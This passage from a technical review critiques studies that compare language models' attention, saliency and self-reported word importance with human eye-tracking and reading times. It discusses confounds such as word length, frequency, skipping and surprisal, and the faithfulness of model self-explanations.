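Size alone seems an unlikely explanation. Bensemann and colleagues found no relation between size and agreement among encoders, and studies of regressions have found that larger decoders match readers better. Neither result is conclusive for Llama, because the encoders had far fewer than 8 billion parameters and the studies of regressions used a different measure of agreement.

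The scoring method may matter more than either explanation. Mouratidi and Poesio score a word by the average attention it receives, which in a decoder favours early words. The instructions before each sentence reduce this bias but don't remove it. If 20 words of instructions came before a ten-word sentence, and a decoder attended equally to every word it could see, the first word of the sentence would still score about twelve times as high as the last. A correlation between such scores and reading times would reflect word order more than importance.

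The only position correction they describe is for attention flow, and it may have diluted the signal. Their saliency scores, averaged over every target token, share the bias towards early words. All three of Llama's correlations may therefore underestimate how well its processing matches the readers'. Comparing each word only with others at the same position, or dividing its attention by what it would receive from a decoder that attends uniformly, would help to show how much of the gap is real.

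### Predicting where readers look back

Other studies avoid this problem by comparing pairs of words. A decoder's attention goes from a later word to an earlier one, and so does a regression. In the nurse sentence, the reader jumped back once from "overdue" to "filed". That pair gets a count of 1, and pairs without a regression get 0. Researchers then test whether the counts are higher for pairs with more attention from the later word to the earlier one.

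Nastase (2025), in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, explains that this comparison is appealing because regressions may reflect readers using earlier text to work out what they are reading, which is roughly what a decoder uses attention for. He adds that researchers still don't fully understand the role of regressions in comprehension.

In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to the Reading Brain dataset, in which 52 native English speakers and 56 learners read five science articles, one sentence at a time, in a brain scanner with an eye tracker. For each layer of a language model, they fitted a regression model that predicted a reader's backward eye movements from the weights of all the attention heads. They then divided the best layer's R² by the R² that the average of the reader's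 own group achieved.

| Model | Heads per layer | Native speakers | Learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 20 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 32 | 53.0% | 62.4% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 40 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 52 | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 64 | 64.1% | 70.1% |

The largest model's attention explained about 10% of the variance in one native speaker's regressions. Its score of 64.1% is higher because it is relative to the group average for native speakers, which itself explained only 15.6% of that variance.

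Part of the increase with size may also come from the number of heads. The 2023 paper describes no separate test sentences, and a regression model with more predictors fits its own data better even if the added predictors are random. With about 7,400 word pairs, 64 random predictors would explain about .9% of the variance, equal to 5.6 points on the scale for native speakers, and 32 would add 2.8 points. Extra heads could therefore account for about a quarter of the 11-point rise from the smallest LLaMA to the largest, and for all of the .9-point rise between the two largest models.

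Gao and colleagues projected that a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 89% for native speakers, but this doesn't follow from their figures. A straight line fitted to the five scores in the table against the logarithm of model size reaches only about 70% at that size.

Gao, Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis on the native speakers with a better test in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (2025). They fitted a ridge regression, which limits overfitting by penalising large coefficients, on 133 sentences and tested it on the remaining 15. They also removed some patterns that all the models share, such as attending to the previous word. Agreement still rose with size from 7 to 65 billion parameters, so the number of heads can't be the whole explanation. However, four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters,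 did not differ significantly in agreement.

The two papers differ slightly on the effect of instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In 2023, two tuned versions of LLaMA scored about half a point to one and a half points below the originals for native speakers, and up to 2.9 points below for learners, which the team described as a small but significant harm. In the 2025 analysis, tuned and untuned models of the same size did not differ. Instruction tuning probably makes little difference to this kind of agreement, at least when people read without being given instructions.

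All the models in the 2023 paper were closer to learners of English than to native speakers, although most of their training text was in English. Brandl and Hollenstein likewise found that first-layer attention agreed better with learners. Gao and colleagues took the 2023 result as a sign that the models' perception of language was not ideal. A simpler explanation is that learners move their eyes in more regular ways. Three fixed patterns (attending to the first word, the previous word or the word itself) explained 8.9% of the variance in learners' regressions and 4.7% in native speakers'. Language models rely on the same patterns, which alone could make them resemble learners.

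Gao and colleagues note that surprisal from larger transformers fits reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. So a larger model may be better at predicting regressions, meaning which earlier word a reader returns to, but worse at predicting how long the reader spends on each word.

### Language models trained on images

*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* uses the same recordings of 52 native speakers to compare text-only models with vision-language models built from them. Excluding one reader with an incomplete eye-tracking record left 51 readers and 7,421 word pairs. The test used only text, so it should show whether training on images changes how a model processes text.

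| Text-only model | Vision-language model | Better at predicting regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Vision-language (*p* = .007) |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | Vision-language (*p* = .002) |
| Mistral-7B | Idefics2-8B | No significant difference (*p* = .17) |

The study improves on the tests by Gao and colleagues by choosing the layer for each article using only the other articles. The researchers also repeated the comparison with features from the tokens' vectors instead of attention weights, and the same two vision-language models performed best. The result therefore doesn't depend on treating attention weights as a measure of importance.

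However, the differences are very small. With features from the vectors, the vision-language model raised R² by .0016 for Qwen2 and .0033 for DeepSeek. With attention, the difference between two smaller Qwen2 models, which have about 1.5 billion language parameters each, was .0015. Such differences can be consistent across readers but barely change the prediction of any one person's eye movements. Training on images made practically no difference to how well the models predicted activity across the whole cortex.

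The study also doesn't show that images caused the improvement. Qwen2-VL was trained on about 1.4 trillion additional tokens of text and images, and DeepSeek-VL on about 400 billion. Some of that additional data was text, which might have helped by itself. The researchers acknowledge this and call for experiments that match the amount of further training.

The third pair, Mistral-7B and Idefics2, fits either explanation. Idefics2 adapts Mistral-7B mainly through a small set of added parameters, so its internal representations stayed much closer to those of the original. Under either explanation, its agreement with readers would therefore change little. Training one copy of a model on text and images, and another on an equal amount of text, would separate the two explanations.

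### The age of the models

No study described here tests a model released after 2024. BERT, which accounts for most of the strong correlations, was released in 2018, and XLNet, ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa in 2019. The original LLaMA models came out in 2023, and Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL in 2024. The vision-language study was published in 2026, but the models it compares were already about two years old.

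The results are weak evidence about the most capable current models. The apparent improvement with size comes mainly from one family of models with at most 65 billion parameters, and BERT's higher scores show that larger or newer models don't always match reading times better. Gao and colleagues discuss DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, but they did not test it. Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

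## Asking a model to name the important words or graph nodes

Outsiders can't compute attention weights or gradients for a closed model, but they can give it a sentence and ask which words matter. One research group has compared such answers with the fixations of ZuCo's readers in two studies. The first used single words that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled, and the second used phrases that GPT-4o arranged in a graph. In both studies, people looked more at what the models marked as important.

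With a closed model, researchers can ask which words matter, or they can change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records how much the answer changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a more recent tool of this kind, MExGen. These methods need many queries (21 for occlusion on a 20-word sentence), but they measure which parts of the input affect the output. The words a model lists when asked may not be the ones that affect its output.

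### How far the answer reflects the model

Early tests of models' explanations of themselves were discouraging. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT judge the sentiment of texts and name the words behind its judgement, then compared its answers with the results of occlusion and other established methods. No method stood out as the most faithful, and the methods often disagreed about which words mattered. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. They concluded that such explanations "should not be trusted in general".

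Later results are more favourable. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open models to classify texts and quote the words that supported the classification. Masking the quoted words reduced the models' preference for the right answer at least as fast as masking words that people had marked, especially over the first tenth of the text. However, the researchers had first sorted the words by their measured effect, and masking the quoted words in random order had a weaker effect. The quoted words therefore included influential ones, but a plain list doesn't show which they are.

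Model size and the wording of the prompt also matter. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own decisions, and larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt brought their edits closer to what people consider important, but made the edits less faithful to the models' own behaviour.

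*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared what models rate as important with what they include in summaries. The researchers had models summarise documents at several lengths and measured how fully the summaries covered each of a set of topics. They then asked the models, and 18 human experts, to rate the importance of the same topics from 1 to 5. For GPT-4o, the correlations were:

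| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its ratings with its ratings on other runs | .76 |
| Its ratings with its own summaries | .50 |
| Its ratings with the experts' ratings | .53 |
| Its summaries with the experts' ratings | .25 |

GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' about twice as well as its summaries did. If the same is true of single words, comparing readers with the words a model says are important will make the model look more human than comparing them with its behaviour would. The experts rated topics and did not have their eyes tracked, so this is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the eye-tracking studies are biased.

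### Sorting words by relevance to a relation

The first of those studies used ZuCo's relation search, in which people looked for a relation such as an award or an employer. Zhang and colleagues used 356 of the 407 sentences, leaving out those for the relation "visited", which they considered ambiguous. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each sentence with the name of its relation, and asked the models to say whether the sentence contained the relation and to sort its words into a high-relevance and a low-relevance group.

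The prompt also included a sample answer for "award", which put "awarded", "Bucher Memorial Prize" and "American Mathematical Society" in the high group and "In", "1923", "the", "inaugural" and "by" in the low group. A model could follow this pattern fairly well by putting names and the most obvious verb in the high group and function words and dates in the low group. In one published result, for a sentence about a man who won a medal in 1892, GPT-3.5 chose "won", "Gold Medal" and "Royal Astronomical Society". These six words average 6 letters, while the other 15 words in the sentence average 4.2.

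If a model gave the wrong yes-or-no answer, the researchers gave it the right one in a second prompt and asked it to generate its answer again. For those sentences, the model was choosing words to fit the answer it had been given. This can't have affected many labels, because GPT-3.5 answered 95.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 98.8%, compared with 93.2% for ZuCo's readers. But it meant the researchers couldn't check whether people's fixations match the words a model chooses when it has misunderstood the sentence.

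The prompt also required a high-relevance group when the relation was absent, as it was in 72 of the task's 407 sentences. It is unclear which words should count as award-related in a sentence that mentions no award.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models' answers. A word counted as highly relevant only if both models had put it in the high group, and every other word went into the low group. This produced 1,162 high-relevance words, about three per sentence, and 6,109 low-relevance words. The rule makes the high group more reliable, but the low group then includes every word the models disagreed on. If people look at those words more than at "the" and "of", the low group's average rises and the difference between the groups shrinks. Analysing the disputed words separately would avoid this.

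### How much of the difference is skipping

With skipped words counted as 0, the relevant words received 1.61 times as many fixations as the others. The preprint's abstract described the averages the wrong way round, and the journal version, *Integrating Large Language Model, EEG, and Eye-Tracking for Word-Level Neural State Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), corrected this.

That ratio is the product of two smaller ones, because people were more likely to look at a relevant word at all (about 70% against 47%) and fixated it slightly more often when they did (1.51 times against 1.40):

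1.61 (fixations per word) = 1.49 (chance of a fixation) × 1.08 (fixations per fixated word)

On a logarithmic scale, where products become sums, this is .476 = .400 + .076. Skipping accounts for the .400, or about five sixths of the total, although Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as people spending significantly more time on relevant words. Hollenstein and colleagues found that ZuCo's readers often skipped short words in all three tasks, including those in which they weren't searching for anything.

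The preprint also compares five duration measures:

| Measure | High relevance | Low relevance | Ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | 113.1 | 110.6 | 1.02 | .0001 |
| Single fixation duration | 71.6 | 79.5 | .90 | .00004 |
| Gaze duration | 133.2 | 124.9 | 1.07 | < .0001 |
| Go-past time | 209.2 | 206.9 | 1.01 | .065 |
| Total reading time | 183.8 | 160.0 | 1.15 | .0003 |

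Zhang and colleagues give no unit for their eye-tracking figures, but they are probably counts of samples, which ZuCo's eye tracker recorded every 2 milliseconds. An average first fixation of 113 samples would last 226 milliseconds, which is normal for reading. Milliseconds seem unlikely because an average of 113 would be about half the usual length and close to ZuCo's cutoff of 100 milliseconds, below which it discards fixations.

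Single fixation duration is the only measure that is lower for relevant words. This is more likely to result from how the study calculated the average than from people looking at relevant words for less time when they fixate them only once. Single fixations are a subset of first fixations, so the two averages should be similar, but the single fixation averages are about a third lower. This would happen if the study counted words with several fixations as having a single fixation duration of 0. People refixated relevant words more often, so the average for those words would include more zeros. If single fixations last as long as other first fixations, the figures imply that 63% of the fixated relevant words received exactly one fixation, compared with 72% of the others. This is consistent with the averages of 1.51 and 1.40 fixations per fixated word.

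The other measures suggest that people went back to relevant words more, but didn't spend more time rereading earlier text before moving past them. Total reading time minus gaze duration is roughly the time spent on a word after the eyes first left it. This was 44% higher for relevant words, while gaze duration was only 7% higher. Go-past time minus gaze duration is the time spent on earlier text before moving on from a word, and this was slightly lower for relevant words. Someone checking a possible answer before pressing a button would read this way, although long names might also need a second look for other reasons.

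All these durations appear to be averages over fixated words only. If skipped words counted as 0, the ratio for total reading time would rise from 1.15 to about 1.7, and skipping would account for roughly three quarters of the effect. A study that uses relative fixation duration with zeros for skipped words would report a much larger effect from the same eye movements.

### Predicting the labels from eye movements

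A follow-up gives some idea of how well eye movements separate the two groups of words. In *From Word Embedding to Reading Embedding*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict the GPT labels from nine ZuCo readers' data. They used equal numbers of high- and low-relevance words, so guessing would be right half the time.

A simple classifier using 12 eye-tracking features, including five duration measures and pupil size, predicted 63.9% of the labels correctly. A rule that ignores durations and calls every fixated word relevant and every skipped word irrelevant would do almost as well. At the fixation rates from the first study, it would be right for 70% of the relevant words and 53% of the others, or 61.5% on average. The comparison is approximate because the first study had twelve readers, but it fits the earlier finding that most of the signal is in whether readers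 skip a word.

Adding brain activity and using a small transformer as the classifier raised accuracy to 68.7%. That accuracy would still be of limited use on ordinary text, where low-relevance words are about five times as common as high-relevance ones. If the simple classifier, with its 63.9% accuracy, had equal error rates in both groups, only about a quarter of the words it flagged as high-relevance would have that label.

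Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on BERT's vectors for the words, without any eye-tracking data, and it predicted 92.7% of the labels correctly. They regard this as support for the labels, because BERT had no information about which relation the readers were looking for. But the result also suggests that the labels depend largely on the words themselves and less on the relation. Names and content words may tend to get the high label whatever the relation, and the classifier could learn from its training examples that words such as "won" or "married" usually get it.

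Training the classifier on seven relations and testing it on the eighth would help separate these explanations. If it still predicted the labels well, the labels would mostly reflect general properties of words. A large drop in performance would show that the labels depend on the relation.

### Building a graph from each sentence

Phrases are awkward to judge one word at a time. The first study acknowledged that "gold" is relevant to an award mainly because "medal" follows it. In *Graph Representations for Reading Comprehension Analysis*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4o divide each ZuCo sentence into nodes (words or phrases) and edges (the relations between them). In one example, the edge "signed with" connects the nodes "Reynolds" and "Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer".

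The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o turned the sentence into a graph. The prompt told it to keep articles and possessives with their phrases and to make all remaining words into edges.
2. The researchers did this three times for each sentence and kept the graph that left out the fewest words. They then removed any words that GPT-4o had added to that graph and corrected misspellings.
3. GPT-4o received the sentence and its nodes and chose the important ones, judging by the "core message" and any target word. For some sentences, it also saw the question that readers had answered.
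4. The researchers pooled the fixations on the words in each node and compared important nodes with the rest.

The paper attributes the labels to a consensus across GPT-4o's outputs, but the published algorithm repeats only the graph construction and collects the importance labels once. In the study of summaries, GPT-4o's topic ratings correlated at only .76 from run to run, so a single set of labels may be fairly noisy.

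The paper also doesn't specify whether a node's fixations are a sum or an average. The difference can be large, as the nurse sentence from the start of the report illustrates:

| Part of the graph | Fixations per word | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node: "The nurse" | 0, 1 | 1 | .5 |
| Edge: "filed" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Node: "the overdue report" | 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The second node gets three times as many fixations as the first if fixations are summed over the words in each node, and twice as many if they are averaged. Summing gives longer phrases higher values even if people look at every word equally. The published values lie between .3 and 1.3, so they are more likely to be averages per word than sums.

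The verb "filed" has the highest average in the table, but a comparison of nodes leaves it out because it belongs to an edge. According to the abstract, the study compares fixations on important nodes and edges, but the results cover only nodes, and the labelling prompt doesn't include a request for important edges. In the word study, GPT-3.5 did label the verb "won", among other words, as relevant to an award.

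Leaving out edges excludes most prepositions and conjunctions, so they can't inflate the difference between important and unimportant nodes as they could in the word study. But nodes still range from "he" to "Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer", and people are far more likely to skip "he".

### Fixations on important nodes

All 12 readers fixated important nodes more than other nodes. The difference averaged .291 fixations, with a standard deviation of .111 across readers. This mean is about nine standard errors from zero, so the difference would almost certainly reappear if other people read the same sentences.

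Zhang and colleagues describe this consistency as evidence of "strong alignment" between GPT-4o's labels and human attention, but consistency across readers doesn't show that the alignment is strong. The researchers compared all 12 readers with the same labels on the same sentences. If GPT-4o tended to label long names as important, they would all show a difference because people rarely skip long names. Testing more readers could confirm the difference but wouldn't identify its cause. The study reports no control for word length or frequency, and no measure of how much the fixations on important and unimportant nodes overlap.

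Its description of individual readers is also inconsistent:

| Reader | Important nodes | Other nodes | Difference | Description in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKW | 1.292 | 1.152 | .140 | Substantial |
| ZJM | 1.263 | 1.105 | .158 | Substantial |
| ZAB | – | – | .236 | Smaller |
| ZPH | – | – | .141 | Smaller |

The first two readers have the highest averages, which may be why the text singles them out, but their differences between important and other nodes are among the smallest. ZKW fixated important nodes 12% more than the others. ZKB, who made the fewest fixations, averaged .562 on important nodes and .316 on the others, or 78% more. A person who looks at nearly everything can't favour important phrases by much, so readers can rank in opposite orders depending on whether the difference is absolute or relative.

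### Agreement with the graph is not agreement with readers

The study also reports AUCs of about .49 to .65 that compare GPT-4o's importance labels with centrality, a family of scores for how well connected a node is in its graph. The calculation uses no eye-tracking data, so these AUCs don't measure agreement with eye movements.

Degree centrality counts the edges attached to a node. PageRank gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it. In a graph with a single edge from "Reynolds" to "Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer", both nodes have the same degree. With the usual settings, PageRank gives .35 to "Reynolds" and .65 to "Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer", because the edge points towards the latter. A node's PageRank score therefore depends partly on which phrase GPT-4o put first in the relation, and that order often follows the grammar of the sentence.

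PageRank's AUC was .58 for the film reviews and .61 for the relation search. For the Wikipedia sentences that people read naturally, it was .65 when GPT-4o was also given a question and .63 when it was not. Degree centrality did about as well. Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, had an AUC of only .49 for the film reviews, marginally worse than random scores.

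These values are modest, and higher ones would be hard to reach because the graphs average only about four or five nodes, so many nodes in a sentence have the same degree. GPT-4o produced both the graphs and the labels, so even an AUC of 1 would show only that its two answers about a sentence are consistent with each other. The study's conclusion that language models show "high consistency" at the level of graph structure is difficult to reconcile with scores this close to .5.

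### Which sentences the graph study used

The paper describes two of ZuCo's three tasks incorrectly, and its number of graphs matches ZuCo's number of sentences in only one:

| Task in ZuCo | Description in the graph study | Sentences in ZuCo | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Natural sentences | 400 | 600 |
| Natural Wikipedia reading | Unconnected words in random order | 300 | 594 |
| Relation search | A cross on the screen, with no text | 407 | 407 |

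The description of the third task can't be right, since a screen without text couldn't yield 407 sentence graphs. The researchers probably used the real sentences and described them wrongly. The 494 surplus graphs are a more serious problem. If some sentences entered the analysis twice, they counted double in the averages, and if the program matched graphs to the wrong recordings, some graphs were compared with fixations from other sentences. The code might settle this. Li promised in the study's online repository, *LLM-Graph-Eyetracking-Align*, to release the code and data, but neither had appeared by December 2025.

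Combining the tasks could also make important nodes average more fixations than the others, even if importance had no effect on reading. Suppose people made 1 fixation on every node in one task and .6 in another. If GPT-4o labelled 60% of the nodes important in the first task and 40% in the second, and both tasks had equally many nodes, important nodes would average .84 fixations and the others .76. ZuCo's readers did skip more words in the relation search than in the other tasks. The study doesn't give fixation results for each task, so we can't tell whether this contributed to the .291.

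### What a sound version would need

A study should first compare important and unimportant nodes within the same sentence, separately for each task, and state how it pools fixations. It should also separate the chance that people look at a phrase from the time they spend on it once they do. An AUC between the labels and the readers' fixations would then measure how well the labels identify what people look at, which neither the average difference nor the centrality scores can do.

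The analysis also has to account for other properties of the text. Jakobi and colleagues note that researchers typically use statistical models to study how linguistic variables affect gaze, and that eye movements differ greatly from person to person. A mixed-effects regression model could include each word's length, frequency, predictability and position. The importance label would have to improve the regression model's predictions for sentences not used to fit it.

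The labels need testing too. Researchers could request them several times, with different wordings and without a sample answer, and report how often the labels change. They could also delete the named words and check whether the model's answer to the reader's question changes more than when they delete other words of similar length. Both tests require only ordinary access to the model, so they would also work for closed models.

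The most informative control would be to ask the model about a relation that people weren't looking for. When people searched a sentence for an award, for example, the model could also label the words in it most relevant to education or nationality. If these labels predicted fixations as well as the award labels did, the agreement would come from general differences between words. If the award labels did better, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had identified what people were looking for.

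## Testing whether word length, frequency and predictability explain the agreement

Readers look longer at words that are long, rare or unexpected. Many importance scores from language models are also higher for such words, so the scores can match reading times for that reason alone. The number of letters in a word often matches reading times better than a language model's scores do, even though counting letters requires no understanding of the sentence.

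In "She won the medal in 1892", word length correlates with the readers' shares more strongly than the invented model does. The Spearman correlation is .94 for the number of characters in each word and .89 for the model.

| | She | won | the | medal | in | 1892 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Readers' share | .125 | .20 | .025 | .35 | 0 | .30 |
| Model's score | .10 | .30 | .05 | .35 | .08 | .12 |

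Word length can't distinguish "she", "won" and "the", which have three letters each, but the model ranks them in the same order as the readers do. A model can therefore be useful even if length correlates more strongly with reading times. It should be judged by how well it predicts the variation in reading times that length doesn't explain.

### Length and frequency in real sentences

Hollenstein and Beinborn measured how strongly the readers' shares and BERT's gradient saliency each follow word length and frequency within a sentence:

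| Correlation with | Readers, ZuCo | BERT, ZuCo | Readers, GECO | BERT, GECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | .75 | .72 | .69 | .65 |
| Frequency | −.52 | −.65 | −.36 | −.48 |

BERT's saliency agreed with the readers at .68 on ZuCo and .54 on GECO, and word length matched them better on both corpora. BERT has no direct information about length, but it responds to frequency, and frequent words tend to be short.

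All of these correlations are weaker when words from different sentences are pooled. On ZuCo, BERT's correlation with length falls from .72 to .36 and its correlation with frequency from −.65 to −.40. Hollenstein and Beinborn infer that the relation between length and importance is more complex than the higher figures suggest. But the lower figures don't make length and frequency a less likely explanation for the .68 agreement, because it is also an average of correlations within sentences.

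A partial correlation gives a rough idea of how much agreement would remain among words of equal length. If *a* is the correlation between readers and model, *b* the one between readers and length, and *c* the one between model and length, the partial correlation is

(*a* − *bc*) ÷ √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

Based on the published averages, controlling for word length lowers BERT's agreement from .68 to about .30 on ZuCo and from .54 to about .17 on GECO. Controlling for frequency instead leaves .53 and .45, so length explains more of the agreement. These figures are estimates, because a partial correlation computed from averages isn't the same as the average of the partial correlations. Controlling for both length and frequency would probably leave even less.

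### Agreement within a word class

Content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, are mostly longer and rarer than function words, such as "the" and "of". Hollenstein and Beinborn found that both the readers and BERT gave more weight to content words, and that the difference was larger in BERT. A model could get a fairly high correlation with human fixations just by giving content words more weight.

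In a 2022 study, Brandl and colleagues compared models with readers one word class at a time. For the film reviews, BERT's attention flow had a correlation of .63 over all words, but attention flow reached only .12 for proper nouns and .16 for both other nouns and verbs. Some drop is expected because reading times differ less between two nouns than between a noun and an article, so noise affects the ranking more. But the same noise affected the E-Z Reader, which simulates eye movements, and its agreement was about the same for every word class. Attention flow therefore seems much better at separating nouns from articles than one noun from another.

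Brandl and colleagues also grouped words by how predictable they were from the four words before them. The transformers agreed better with readers on predictable words than on unpredictable ones. The E-Z Reader had a correlation of .3 to .4 even for the least predictable words. On the film reviews, the transformers did better than the E-Z Reader only for words with a probability above .03.

The E-Z Reader calculates its fixation times partly from word frequency and predictability, so its steadier results show how closely such properties can match human fixations when a program combines them well. The ranking by word rarity also did well on the film reviews, despite giving proper nouns too much weight. Brandl and colleagues ask how much such low-level patterns drive eye movements, rather than the meaning of the wider context. The E-Z Reader doesn't combine these properties as well as possible.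 *Eyettention II* (2026), which describes a neural network that predicts eye movements, found that on Chinese sentences the E-Z Reader underestimated the effect of word length and missed the effect of surprisal on reading times.

### Adding the model's score to a regression model

A more direct test compares two regression models. The baseline predicts reading times from properties of the text alone, and the second model adds the language model's importance score. If the second predicts reading times better on text that neither was fitted to, the score contains information that the text properties don't. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) describes length and frequency as the standard baseline, because readers skip short, frequent words more often and fixate them more briefly.

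For the medal sentence, the best straight-line prediction from length alone is

share = .125 × number of characters − .25

This predicts .125 for each three-letter word and .375 for "medal". "Won" gets .075 more of the readers' time than predicted, and "the" gets .10 less. The *R*² is .82, and adding the model's score raises it to .86. That increase isn't evidence for the model, because a column of random numbers would raise *R*² by the same amount on average, so the comparison has to use unseen text.

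An effect can disappear after controlling for word properties such as length. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) steered a language model towards text that would take people more or less time to read. Reading times changed as intended, but for native speakers, differences in word length and prevalence (the proportion of native speakers who know a word) fully explained the change. For second-language readers, part of the effect remained.

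### Attention in BERT and Llama after controls

Mouratidi and Poesio applied this test to the two Wikipedia tasks in ZuCo. Their baseline contained each word's length, frequency, class (content or function) and surprisal under the language model being tested. They then added raw attention, attention flow or gradient saliency, and calculated *R*² on the held-out 20% of the data.

| | BERT | Llama 3.1-8B |
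|---|---|---|
| Scores that improved on the baseline | All three | Raw attention and saliency; attention flow in one condition only |
| Best score | Attention flow | Raw attention |
| *R*² with the best score added | About .5 | .3 to .4 |
| Other strong predictors | Length, surprisal | Length, surprisal |

Scores from both models therefore helped predict human fixations beyond what the text features explained. For BERT, the attention scores were stronger predictors than any text feature. With attention flow in the regression model, frequency and word class no longer contributed significantly, presumably because attention flow already reflected them. Llama's strongest predictor was also raw attention, but word length was nearly as strong in the relation search. Llama's attention flow and saliency did not contribute significantly in that task.

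BERT's *R*² of .5 comes from attention flow and the text features together. Llama's regression models included the same data on length, frequency and word class, but their *R*² was no more than .4 even with raw attention added. Unless BERT's surprisal is much more informative than Llama's, BERT's attention flow probably adds at least .1.

However, part of that gain may come from sentence length. Mouratidi and Poesio used shares of a sentence's total for both readers and models, and shares are higher in short sentences. The text features they name don't include sentence length, but attention shares indirectly reflect it, so even a model that gave every word in a sentence an equal share would improve on the baseline. Llama's attention flow should have had the same advantage but barely helped, so sentence length probably isn't the whole explanation. Adding the number of words in the sentence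 to the baseline would show how much of the gain it explains.

BERT's surprisal is also a doubtful control for readers' expectations, because it can draw on the words that follow, which people mostly haven't seen when they first read a word. Using surprisal from the same left-to-right model in both baselines would be a better control and make BERT and Llama easier to compare.

### How surprisal predicts reading times

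After "The nurse filed the overdue", a language model might give "report" a probability of 1/4 and "violin" a probability of 1/1,024. With base-2 logarithms, their surprisals would be 2 and 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, reading time increases linearly with surprisal, so "violin" should add five times as much reading time as "report".

Surprisal has a reliable effect on total fixation time, but a smaller one than length. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish readers, found that an increase of one standard deviation in length raised total fixation time by .27 standard deviations. The same increase in surprisal raised it by .087, and the same increase in frequency lowered it by .066.

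The baseline needs separate terms for frequency and surprisal. According to the review *Prediction in reading*, Shain (2024) analysed six corpora in *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* and found that GPT-2's surprisal predicted reading times independently of frequency.

*Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* analyzed how long people look at a word separately from whether they skip it. In the Dundee, GECO and Provo corpora, surprisal uniquely explained less than 1% of the variance in gaze duration, while properties of the word itself, such as its frequency and class, uniquely explained 2% to 8%. For skipping, a word's length and its distance from the previous fixation accounted for 94% of the explained variation.

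Studies that count skipped words as zeros most need to control for length, because their scores depend heavily on skipping. They can't fully control for distance from the previous fixation, because that distance varies between readers and the scores are averaged across readers.

### Attention beyond surprisal

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, tested a decoder's attention against a stricter baseline. For the Dundee corpus, the baseline included word length, position in the sentence, frequency, GPT-2's surprisal, saccade length and whether the reader had fixated the previous word. They then added a measure of how far GPT-2's attention shifts from one word to the next, using weights from the top layer, adjusted for the size of the vectors they multiply. If the weights on three tokens change from .6, .4 and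 0 to .2, .3 and .5, the shift is .4 + .1 + .5 = 1.

Larger shifts were associated with longer reading times on held-out data. The effect was small, at 1.05 milliseconds of go-past time per standard deviation, compared with 3.81 for surprisal. In a second dataset, where people pressed a button to reveal each word, the effect was 6.59 milliseconds, compared with 2.82 for surprisal.

A decoder's attention can therefore predict reading times beyond length, frequency and surprisal. But this measure records how much the attention pattern changes when the model reaches a word, whereas the importance scores in most comparisons record how much attention the word receives. These changes were larger at nouns that ended the subject of a sentence, so they may reflect the effort of moving from one part of a sentence to the next.

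### Why larger models can be worse controls

The best language model doesn't necessarily give the best estimate of how surprising a word is to a reader. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...?* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that, in two families of models, the larger the model, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names and overestimated how long they spend on function words.

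Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that surprisal from most models fits reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that the fit then gets worse. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) traces the decline to rare words, which large models learn to predict far better than people can. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that the decline isn't due to models having seen the eye-tracking texts during training.

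*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading times mainly follow simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. The paper argues that readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds and have to start preparing the saccade well before that, so they often can't have worked out how the preceding words fit together. On Provo, the frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer. Across three families of language models, those whose surprisal most resembled these simple statistics also matched reading times best.

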